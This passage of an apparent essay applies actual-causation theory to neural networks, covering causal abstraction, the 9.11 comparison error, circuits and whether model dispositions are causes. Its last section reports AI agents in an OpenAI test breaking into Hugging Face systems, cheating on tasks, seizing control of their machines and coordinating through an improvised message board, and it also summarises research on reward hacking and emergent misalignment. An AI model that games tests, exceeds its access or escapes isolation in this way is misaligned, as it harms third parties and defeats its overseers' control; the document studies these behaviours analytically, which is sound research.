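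Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable for the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, since the untrained models don't solve the task.

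This seriously weakens a good match as evidence about causes. If an engineer finds a variable for "the order of the names" in a random network, that variable's value can't explain a wrong answer in the way she hoped, because she could switch to a different algorithm, find its variables with a different map, and name a different cause.

One reply is to allow only rotations and similar linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly as the model learned the task. They can therefore distinguish a network that has learned something from one that hasn't. But there is evidence that networks store some information in ways that linear maps can't separate, and the restriction would hide those variables. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to balance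 a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Researchers faced a similar choice with probes, which are small networks trained to read information from a larger network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers proposed remedies such as testing how much a probe could memorise and penalising complicated probes, but never agreed on one. At least one group has since applied the memorisation test to causal abstraction.

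We could also require that the map work on inputs it was not trained on. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their experiments weaken this reply because they measured accuracy on new inputs, but the trained maps did not fit every algorithm. For the task with four items, one algorithm copied the first item before computing the answer, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

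Beckers and Halpern derive the translation of interventions from $\tau$, the translation of states, because an earlier definition let researchers choose the two separately. Under that definition, a model where $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and a model where the two are independent could each be an abstraction of the other, as long as researchers translated "set $X_1$" in the first model as "set both to the same value" in the second. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that $\tau$ also needs limits.

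*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proposes a stricter kind of constructive abstraction that adds a consistency condition for each mechanism in the coarse model. These conditions could exclude some contrived matches, because a coarse model would no longer qualify just by giving the right results as a whole.

None of these restrictions is likely to help with the third neuron. The head model uses the neurons directly, without an alignment map, and its only substantial equation, the one for $F$, is correct in all eight settings.

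## Whether the levels agree when real models are measured

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion weights, sometimes answers 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers have explained this error in terms of neurons, attention heads and the way the model splits up numbers, so we can check whether the conflict in the small network also occurs in a real one.

### The 9.11 error in neurons and in heads

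The research lab Transluce gave a neuron-level explanation in October 2024. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had used a second language model to describe every neuron in the model, and the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. Researchers could search the neurons by topic and turn whole groups up or down. For the number 9.11, they mainly suspected neurons for Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. This would explain the error, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that turning these concepts down reduced the error rate by 21%.

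If turning down a group of neurons corrects one particular answer, the group satisfies AC2 for that answer and contains at least one actual cause. The group itself is probably not an actual cause, since a large group is unlikely to be minimal. We also can't tell from an error rate which answers changed. Where the model still answered 9.11, the neurons may have played no part, or something else may have been enough to produce that answer without them.

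Sandoval looked at attention heads instead. The error depended on the wording around the question. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model always chose 9.11. With only "Answer:" after it, the model always chose 9.8. Sandoval then ran the failing prompt with some activations replaced by those from the successful prompt. Replacing a layer's whole state produced nonsense. Replacing only the attention part of layer 10 gave the right answer, but the same replacement at layer 9 or 11 did not.

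Layer 10 has 32 heads. According to Sandoval, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, but seven never were. The odd-numbered heads never worked, even when all 16 were used together.

We can write this as a causal model. Let $e_i$ be 1 if even-numbered head $i$ behaves as it does on the failing prompt, and 0 if it behaves as on the successful one. The reported results then fit the equation

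$$F=1\text{ if } e_1+e_2+\dots+e_{16}\ge 9,\quad\text{and } F=0\text{ otherwise.}$$

This has the same form as the small network, with a threshold of 9 out of 16 instead of 2 out of 3. All 16 variables are 1 on the failing prompt, so eight of them must change to remove the failure. Each of the 12,870 sets of eight even heads is therefore an actual cause, and each head belongs to half of these sets.

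| Change to the failing prompt or its run | Reported answer | Halpern–Pearl claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in the other wording | 9.8 | The wording is a but-for cause |
| Replace any eight even heads | 9.8 | Each set of eight is an actual cause |
| Replace seven even heads | 9.11 | No set of seven or fewer even heads is a cause |
| Replace all 16 odd heads | 9.11 | No set made up only of odd heads is a cause |
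| Replace the whole state of a layer | nonsense | Depends on how we define the failure |

The conflict over the third neuron can arise here too. If someone merged ten of the even heads into one variable and the other six into another, replacing the ten would be enough and replacing the six would not. The group of ten would be a but-for cause and the other six heads would not be part of any cause, although each of those six is part of thousands of causes when every head has its own variable.

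Sandoval tested sets of even heads and sets of odd heads separately, so an odd head could still be part of a cause. This would be true if seven even heads and one odd head could repair the answer together.

### A repair and a cause

The last row of the table shows that an intervention can remove an error without repairing anything. When changing the layer's state makes the model output nonsense, the model no longer says 9.11, so the original state is a but-for cause of "the model says 9.11". The model still fails to say 9.8, however, so this intervention doesn't show that the state is a but-for cause of "the model fails to say 9.8". Almost any serious damage to a network will stop it from giving one particular wrong answer, so researchers who want to know why a model said 9.11 rather than 9.8 should include that contrast in their definition of the effect.

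A repair can also work through a component that did nothing during the failure. Suppose an inactive unit would write "9.8" if someone forced it on. Forcing it on would correct the answer, so the unit's inactivity counts as a but-for cause under AC2, just as Putin's failure to water the houseplant would if the modeller allowed it. Sandoval's repair is less open to this objection because the heads have the replacement activations when the model answers the same question correctly.

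Sandoval also reversed the transplant. Giving the successful prompt the failing prompt's attention at layer 10 produced the error every time. This makes it less likely that the original repair merely overrode an error from somewhere else. Strictly, though, the reversed test is about the correct answer, and it shows that attention at layer 10 was a but-for cause of the model answering 9.8 on the successful prompt.

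An error may not be repairable where it becomes visible. When Sandoval converted each layer's running sum into a prediction, the predictions for the two prompts diverged at layer 25. But replacing the attention part had no effect from layer 11 to layer 28.

### How far to trust the threshold

I would not rely much on the number eight, because the paper's results for single heads are inconsistent. A figure shows each even head repairing the answer by itself, but a table gives single heads a success rate of 0%. If the figure is right, each even head is a but-for cause and none of the 12,870 sets is minimal.

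The amount of testing is also unclear. Running every set of eight even heads 50 times would take 643,500 runs, but the paper reports more than 3,000 trials and four to five hours of computing time, with one prompt run at a time. Repeating a prompt adds little anyway, because the model always picked its highest-scoring token and so should give the same answer each time.

Sandoval explains the threshold by saying that a correct comparison needs five features, that each even head contributes to two or three of them, and that only eight heads guarantee all five. This can't be right if one contributing head is enough to activate a feature. If every set of eight even heads works, at most seven even heads can lack a given feature, so at most one set of seven can miss it. The five features could therefore make at most five sets of seven fail, but Sandoval reports that all 11,440 possible sets fail.

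A split between even and odd heads would be surprising in itself. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason why training would give the even ones a common function.

In Woodward's terms, the relation between these heads and this kind of error also has hardly any breadth. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and the model made the error on only two of them. The transplant corrected 9.8 against 9.11 but never corrected 10.9 against 10.11, although the text of the paper reports four successes out of five.

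### Whether the heads refute the neurons

Sandoval also examined neurons, using Transluce's software. From layers 7 to 15, Sandoval picked the eight that were most overactive when the question came in the model's chat format, which produces the error. Their activations were barely different in the format that produces the correct answer. One neuron's activation was 1.80 in the chat format and 1.68 in the successful one. Pushing the eight neurons towards their values on the successful prompt did not correct the answer.

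The eight neurons are therefore not a cause at those values, at least with nothing else held fixed. This does not rule out Transluce's explanation, because Sandoval chose the neurons by how much their activity differed and does not report switching off the Bible-verse neurons again. A neuron could be equally active in both formats and still be a cause of the error in one of them. The third neuron would be part of a cause even if it were on for every prompt.

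The two explanations also concern different events. In the small network, the results conflicted because $n_3=1$ and $H_2=1$ were two names for one event. Here, the verse neurons are in MLPs and the heads are in an attention layer. Both could belong to one causal chain, in which some neurons affect what the heads attend to or the heads affect later neurons. An experimenter could test this by switching off the verse neurons and checking whether the attention at layer 10 changes, then holding that attention at its actual value and checking whether the answer still improves.

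In a third explanation, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to tokenisation. The model may receive 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then compare only the last pieces. Tokenisation alone can't produce the error, because the model answered correctly when given the same numbers in Sandoval's other wording. It also compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both wordings. Tokenisation could still be a but-for cause along with the wording, as the disposition and the prompt both were in the small network.

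### One wrong sign at a time

Long calculations that go wrong at one symbol provide a better test of single failures. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) describe a model that answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus, then did everything else correctly. They collected such errors from five open language models in two kinds of problem: determinants (numbers calculated from a grid of numbers) and integration by parts (a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign at each step).

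For each error, the researchers replayed the model's own solution up to the wrong sign and intervened only at that point. In every model, the wrong sign's lead over the right one peaked in the last quarter of the layers for most errors. The layer-by-layer contributions suggested that the push toward the wrong sign came from a few late MLP layers in four of the models, and no single attention head accounted for it.

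Agarwal and colleagues then took the direction that separates minus from plus and subtracted it from the running sum. In Llama-3.3-70B, this changed the sign in 13 of 14 held-out integration errors. Random directions of the same size had no such effect. In Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, the same intervention changed almost nothing.

These results concern individual answers, so we can translate them fairly directly into claims about causes. If we treat the amount of "minus" in the running sum as a variable, and allow the values that the subtraction produces, that variable was a but-for cause in the 13 cases but not in most of Phi-4's errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, and that the wrong sign leads by a much larger margin. The actual causes of its errors may therefore be sets of several layers. A researcher who knew only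 that all five models settle the sign late could not have predicted this difference.

The same subtraction also broke answers in which the minus sign was correct, and in Llama it broke none of the 72 correct answers with a plus. The direction thus seems to carry the minus sign itself, whether or not the sign is a mistake. A component can therefore be the actual cause of a wrong answer without being defective, and an engineer who permanently removed this direction would replace one kind of error with another.

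One of Llama's late layers also supported whichever sign the model was already writing. Such a layer can be a but-for cause of the wrong sign even when something earlier determined the sign.

### Circuits of components and circuits of neurons

Most research on circuits looks for the units that matter for a task on average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two levels in this way, using five small language models and six tasks that include addition, logic and school science questions. The units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks at one level, and single MLP neurons at the other.

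For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept in at least half of the examples. They estimated the contributions with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which score all the units at once instead of patching each one separately.

| Measure (EAP-IG, then RelP) | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
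|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The coarse circuits varied little between examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as removing its own. The neuron circuits mattered mainly for their own task, but they included few of the neurons that were important on any one example.

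Part of the first result follows from the size of the units. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit containing a tenth of the components has 23. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 20, so the circuits could hardly have differed much between examples or tasks.

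The two levels need not contradict each other here, because an MLP block can matter on every example while different neurons inside it produce the effect each time. In the small network, the layer's state was a but-for cause whichever neurons were on. The levels would conflict only if the same event were part of a cause at one level and not at the other, and accuracy on a whole task can't show whether that happens.

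As with the verse neurons, if removing a circuit changes an answer, that circuit contains at least one actual cause of the answer. Another task's circuit may contain one too. Li and Subramani also studied how models reach correct answers, and errors could have different causes.

Addition and choosing the right name in a sentence were exceptions. The components that belonged only to the addition circuit were specific to that task, since removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. In the name task, removing the neuron circuit had no effect.

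The estimation method affected which components were found even more than the task did. On a scale from 0 (no units in common) to 1 (identical), the component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two researchers who agree on the level and the task can therefore get very different lists of components if they use different methods.

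Li and Subramani also tested sparse autoencoder features in one model. The features were about as specific to their task as neurons were, and only slightly more consistent between examples. This result is preliminary, but it gives little support to the hope that features would combine the advantages of both levels.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Different lists of components need not mean that the network works in different ways. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. The task was always the same, but the words were rare in some runs and common in others.

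The study extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of five Pythia models and five mixtures of words. The extraction algorithm, ACDC, goes through the connections between components and removes each one that can be cut with little change to the output. In the largest model, about 2.6% of the 80,581 connections remained.

The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and the circuits for rare words were larger, but these differences don't establish that the models handle rare words differently. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of word also helped with the other kinds. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words made no reliable difference. Even repeated extractions with the same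 kind of word produced different circuits.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their tests detected the difference. For the copying task, the tests could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. The team did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

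We can see how several circuits can coexist by going back to the three neurons. A circuit has to be enough to produce the behaviour when everything else is off, whereas changing an actual cause has to remove it. When all three neurons are on, the two come apart in an orderly way:

| The network fails at a sum of | Smallest circuits | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | each neuron alone | all three neurons together |
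| 2 or more | each pair | each pair |
| 3 | all three neurons together | each neuron alone |

In the first row, three researchers could each find a correct circuit, and the three circuits could share no neurons, although the failure has only one actual cause. So researchers can disagree about circuits without disagreeing about causes. ACDC also may not find the smallest possible circuit, because it removes connections one at a time and the order can affect which ones remain.

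The level of description also affected the measured accuracy. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the algorithm removed, so a head with one selected connection may keep hundreds. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with a test that keeps only the selected connections. A circuit of connections can therefore look nearly complete when most of its measured accuracy comes from connections outside it.

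In small networks, researchers can list every explanation instead of sampling a few. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with networks that compute logical functions. Méloux's team found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the tests of causal abstraction for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

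Two algorithms that always give the same answers can differ in how many of their steps caused a particular answer. Suppose a network answers 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and in this case only the first is on. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that not both are. Another checks for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and answers 1 if either holds. In the first algorithm, both intermediate results are but-for causes of the answer. In the second, only "first but not second" is, because changing the other result to 1 would leave the answer at 1.

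### Testing a single answer

The same average effect can come from very different patterns of causation. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, part of an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, gives the example of a head with an average effect of 0.5 over 100 prompts. The head may contribute moderately to every answer, or decide half of the answers and have no effect on the rest. In the second case, explaining a single failure requires knowing whether the head decided that answer.

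The framework therefore proposes a Halpern–Pearl test for circuits, which would find the actual causes for each prompt separately and then count how often each component is a cause. In the May 2026 copy, the script for this test was only a stub. The planned method is a shortcut that switches off every component except the candidate, then restores the others step by step until the answer depends on the candidate.

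The definition on that page would need repair first. Like the 2005 version, it allows other components to be set to values they did not have, but it omits the sufficiency condition. As worded, AC2 holds whenever changing the component together with others alters the output, which makes every component a cause. For example, suppose we add a fourth neuron to the small network, connect it to nothing, and switch it off along with the first two. The failure would disappear, and the unconnected neuron would count as a cause of it. Both versions of Halpern's definition rule this out.

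Exact tests of single predictions exist for inputs. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* finds every actual cause among up to 28 input variables, and 68.7% of the cases in its experiments had more than one. A language model has far more internal components, but a researcher can still test a small part of one completely. The 16 even heads in Sandoval's model form 65,535 sets, and running the model once for each set would show which sets correct the 9.11 answer and which of those are minimal. Including the odd heads would raise the number of sets to about 4.3 billion.

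## Whether a disposition of the whole model can be an actual cause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The test measured whether the agents could exploit software weaknesses, and many looked for ways to cheat. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, OpenAI attributed this partly to tendencies of the models, which rarely gave up and had cheated increasingly often during training.

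This explanation belongs in the disposition row of the table of five models, where the network's tendency to fail was a but-for cause of its failure. That row relies on the disputed assumption that a tendency can be a variable in a causal model.

*The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) explains the usual terms with a fragile glass. Fragility is a disposition, shattering is its manifestation, and the molecular bonding that makes the glass shatter when struck is its causal basis. One disposition can have several bases. For example, crystal glasses and eggshells are both fragile but have different structures. For a language model, the tendency to cheat on tests is the disposition, an act of cheating is a manifestation, and the basis is whatever in the weights produces such acts.

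### Whether the basis does all the work

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three Theses about Dispositions*, argue that dispositions have causal bases, that they are distinct from those bases, and that they are not causally active. A glass's molecular bonding and the blow that strikes it are together enough to break it, so its fragility does not contribute to the breaking. By the same reasoning, a model's weights and the prompt are enough to produce an act of cheating, and the model's tendency to cheat contributes nothing.

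McKitrick rejects the assumption that when one set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other properties can be causes of it. A crimson cape that provokes a bull is also red and coloured, and if only one of these properties could be causally effective, it is hard to see what would determine which one. The cape's being crimson and its being red are not two separate events, so counting both as causes avoids the coincidence that worries philosophers, in which two separate events are each sufficient for almost every effect. The same is true of a model's having certain weights and its having a certain tendency. The assumption would also cast doubt on neurons and attention heads as causes, because the voltages in the computer chips are enough to produce the output.

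We can write the argument as a causal model. Let $B=1$ if the weights contain a basis for cheating, $T=1$ if the model tends to cheat, $P=1$ if it receives the test, and $F=1$ if it cheats. On the view that the basis does all the work,

$$T=B,\qquad F=B\wedge P.$$

Setting $T$ to 0 doesn't change $F$, so the tendency is not a cause. But this intervention describes a network that has everything it needs to cheat on the test but has no tendency to cheat, which makes no sense. If we write $F=T\wedge P$ instead, the tendency becomes a cause, but only through the same nonsensical intervention. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables excludes both causal models. If we put $B$ and $T$ in separate causal models, each is a but-for cause in its own model, and the two claims don't conflict.

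A tendency can be a but-for cause even when none of its bases is one alone. If two mechanisms in the weights would each lead to cheating, removing either one leaves the other. The actual cause is then the pair of mechanisms, whereas the tendency is a but-for cause by itself. This fits a proposal McKitrick discusses, that a disposition is the property of having one or another of its bases. Critics reply that such a mixture may be too varied to count as one property. She answers that some mixtures are quite natural. For example, we group several chemicals as opiates because they relieve pain by binding to the same receptors. But an animal might react aggressively to anything that is red, moves back and forth or smells of blood, and these triggers have little in common. A tendency to cheat could be like either example, depending on how similar its mechanisms are.

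### Whether the explanation is empty

Another objection is that "it cheated because it tends to cheat" is as empty as the explanation Molière mocked, that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The philosopher Ned Block argues that a logical connection explains why such a power goes with sleep, so we have no reason to assume a causal connection as well.

McKitrick replies that a logical connection between two descriptions does not rule out a causal connection between the things described. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but something still caused the fire. She grants that citing opium's power to induce sleep explains little, and that describing how morphine binds to receptors in the brain explains more.

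Frank Jackson, who denies that dispositions are causally active, still thinks it informative to mention a glass's fragility. We learn from it that the glass broke because of its own nature and not because of a peculiarity in how someone struck it. Similarly, if we say that a model cheated because it tends to cheat, we deny that it cheated because of a peculiarity in the prompt. That claim could be false, and we can check it by giving the model other tests and giving other models the same test.

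In *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, McKitrick (2005) argues that the answer depends on what causal relevance means, but that dispositions are causally relevant on all the most plausible accounts. They easily pass the but-for test, since a tablet that wasn't soluble would not have dissolved. The harder problem for a Halpern–Pearl model is defining the disposition so that this test makes sense.

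### A tendency that is neither the act nor a record

Suppose $T=1$ means that the model would cheat if it received this particular test. Then the equation $F=T\wedge P$ is true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. The tendency and the act are too closely related to be separate variables. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, notes that the effect of one variable on another is undefined if the two are logically related.

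We could instead define the tendency by the model's behaviour on other tests, such as cheating on more than half of 100 other tests. This definition no longer implies that the model will cheat on the test in question, but it makes $T$ only a record of other acts. If close supervision had stopped the model from cheating on those 100 tests, the record would show no cheating, and the model might still have cheated on this one. The weights cause both the record and the act, and neither causes the other.

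$T$ can be a cause only if it stands for a lasting state of the model that produces cheating on many tests, and that someone could change without directly determining what the model does on this test. The record is then evidence of that state. Whether a model has such a state is an empirical question, because it could also cheat on 100 tests for 100 unrelated reasons.

If the state exists, citing it has advantages. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program during training and copied the original instead. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools didn't allow, so it took control of its machine and changed the time. The two acts have few individual steps in common. A tendency to use forbidden routes when the intended one is blocked explains both and predicts others. The tendency is also more proportional to its effects than any one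 route is, if the model would have found another route had that one been closed.

### What it means to reduce a tendency

To apply a but-for test to a tendency, we ask what would have happened if the tendency had been weaker. Dong uses total cholesterol to show how such a question can lack an answer. Suppose a clinical trial uses diet to keep one group's total cholesterol high and another's medium, and the second group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. We can't conclude that lowering total cholesterol reduces the risk by that much. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, and a medium total can consist of medium amounts of both or of high LDL and low HDL.

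On Dong's account, an intervention is well defined for a given study if the effect of interest is reasonably definite and researchers can identify that effect from the intervention with the resources they have. An intervention on total cholesterol fails the first condition when the outcome is heart disease, though it might meet it for some other outcome. Holding LDL fixed doesn't solve the problem, because changing the total then means changing HDL.

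The tendency to cheat can fail in the same way. Suppose a model searches for leaked answers on 30 of 100 tests and tampers with the scoring on 10 others. We could halve its cheating by stopping 20 of the searches, or by stopping all the tampering and 10 of the searches. Only the second change would have been sure to prevent a particular act of tampering. "The tampering would not have happened if the model had been half as inclined to cheat" is neither true nor false until someone says which kind of cheating would have decreased. The two changes are equivalent for a researcher who only wants to know how many test results to discard, so the total amount of cheating is a good variable for that purpose.

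Dong also describes variables that are ambiguous because people disagree about the concept behind them, with race as the main example. Cheating has some of this ambiguity. OpenAI remarks that finding hidden shortcuts can be what one wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to decide during training which shortcuts count as cheating. Two engineers who decide this differently would change different behaviour while both claiming to reduce cheating.

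Then there is the choice of method. Retraining changes the weights, steering changes activations while the model runs, and a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the task) changes neither the weights nor the method of calculation. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of a commercial product. (The report names ChatGPT in one passage and the coding tool Codex in another.)

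Whether the new instructions reduced the tendency to cheat depends on whether that tendency belongs to the model's weights or to the whole product. A glass with supports inside it may survive a blow and still be fragile. If the tendency belongs to the weights, the instructions work like those supports and belong with the prompt $P$. But McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on the surroundings, so that an object stops being vulnerable once someone builds a fortress around it. If the tendency belongs to the whole product, the instructions work like the fortress and change $T$. An engineer who reports that the tendency caused the incident should say which tendency she means, because rewriting the instructions would have removed the product's tendency but only kept the weights' tendency from showing.

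### Steering a character trait

Two studies from 2025 seem to offer a more direct way of changing a disposition. In *Persona Vectors*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. They instructed two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to display a trait such as sycophancy in some replies and avoid it in others, then averaged the activations for each kind of reply and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the activations while the model wrote made it display the trait, and subtracting the vector suppressed it. Further training could also shift a model along a vector, and the larger the shift, the more the model displayed the trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

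Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. Strengthening one feature, which they called the "toxic persona", in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model made them rarer. Further training on a few hundred good examples also restored the retrained model's normal behaviour.

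These interventions affect behaviour on many subjects at once, as we would expect if they acted on a general disposition. Still, the activation of a direction can't be the disposition itself, because a disposition persists when it isn't being exercised. A glass is fragile while it sits on a shelf, and a model that tends to cheat has that tendency while it writes a recipe, when the relevant direction may be inactive. The activation is better seen as a step between the disposition and the act. A lasting shift in the model's usual activations, like the shifts Chen and colleagues measured after training, is a closer match for the disposition.

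The direction might also merely accompany the real cause. McKitrick takes an example from Block in which a metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. In this metal, electrical conductivity always rises with thermal conductivity, so the bomb would not have exploded if the rod's electrical conductivity hadn't risen, even though only the thermal conductivity mattered. Steering is better evidence than such a correlation, because the researcher changes the direction herself. But if the vector mixes a trait with something else, such as a hostile tone, she changes both. She would have to separate the two and steer with each while holding the other at its actual value.

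Chen and colleagues also found that the effect of a vector depends on when it is applied. Adding the vector for a bad trait, such as evil, makes a model behave worse while it is answering, but adding it during training made the model less likely to acquire the trait, apparently because the training no longer had to push the model in that direction.

Later work from Anthropic suggests that cheating is a mixed variable. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also became more deceptive in other situations. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So two models can cheat equally often but have quite different dispositions, just as two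 patients with the same total cholesterol can have different risks of heart disease.

### What the Hugging Face reports named as causes

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the break-in for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The two reports name causes of several kinds:

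| Named cause or condition | Report | Kind of variable |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks were impossible | both | the task the agent received |
| The models rarely gave up | OpenAI | disposition |
| The agents were inclined to help their peers | Wijk and colleagues | disposition |
| The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got their answers | Wijk and colleagues | belief during the run |
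| Other agents' messages drew them away from their task | OpenAI | interaction between agents |
| Training had sometimes rewarded cheating | OpenAI | origin of a disposition |
| The test ran without the usual safeguards | OpenAI | surroundings |

Most of these are compatible, since one causal model could contain them all. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. If the break-in needed all three, each was a but-for cause.

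The evidence for this is mostly about rates. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That strongly suggests that impossible tasks led agents to the board. It doesn't establish that no agent would have broken in without impossible tasks, because agents with other tasks used the board too.

For persistence, OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the board. But reducing the allowance is a different intervention from training a model to give up sooner. A smaller allowance removes the opportunity to keep trying, and it also cuts short honest attempts that need a lot of time.

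The reports differ on what the agents wanted. According to OpenAI, they were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. Convincing the agents that Hugging Face held no solutions might have prevented the attack if solutions were what they wanted, but they could still have had a reason to break in if they wanted information about the scorer.

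The case for treating a disposition as a cause is fairly strong here because so many agents could have done what any one of them did. OpenAI reports that two agents independently gained the same unauthorised control over the machines that ran their tests on the same night. If we use each agent's actions as variables, stopping one agent might therefore have changed little. But the agents were copies of only a few models, so a change in one model's tendencies would have affected hundreds of them. The tendency may therefore have been a but-for cause even if no single agent's action was. We would need a separate variable for each model, since at least two took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release. The research model was responsible for most of the activity.

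OpenAI also looked for the origin of these tendencies in the research model's training. During one training run, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that should not have been shared, rose sharply. As in the cholesterol example, someone who tracked only the total would have missed the change that mattered.

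OpenAI is the only source for this part of the explanation. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training. They also couldn't run the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so they couldn't repeat the test on that model with one of the suspected causes removed.
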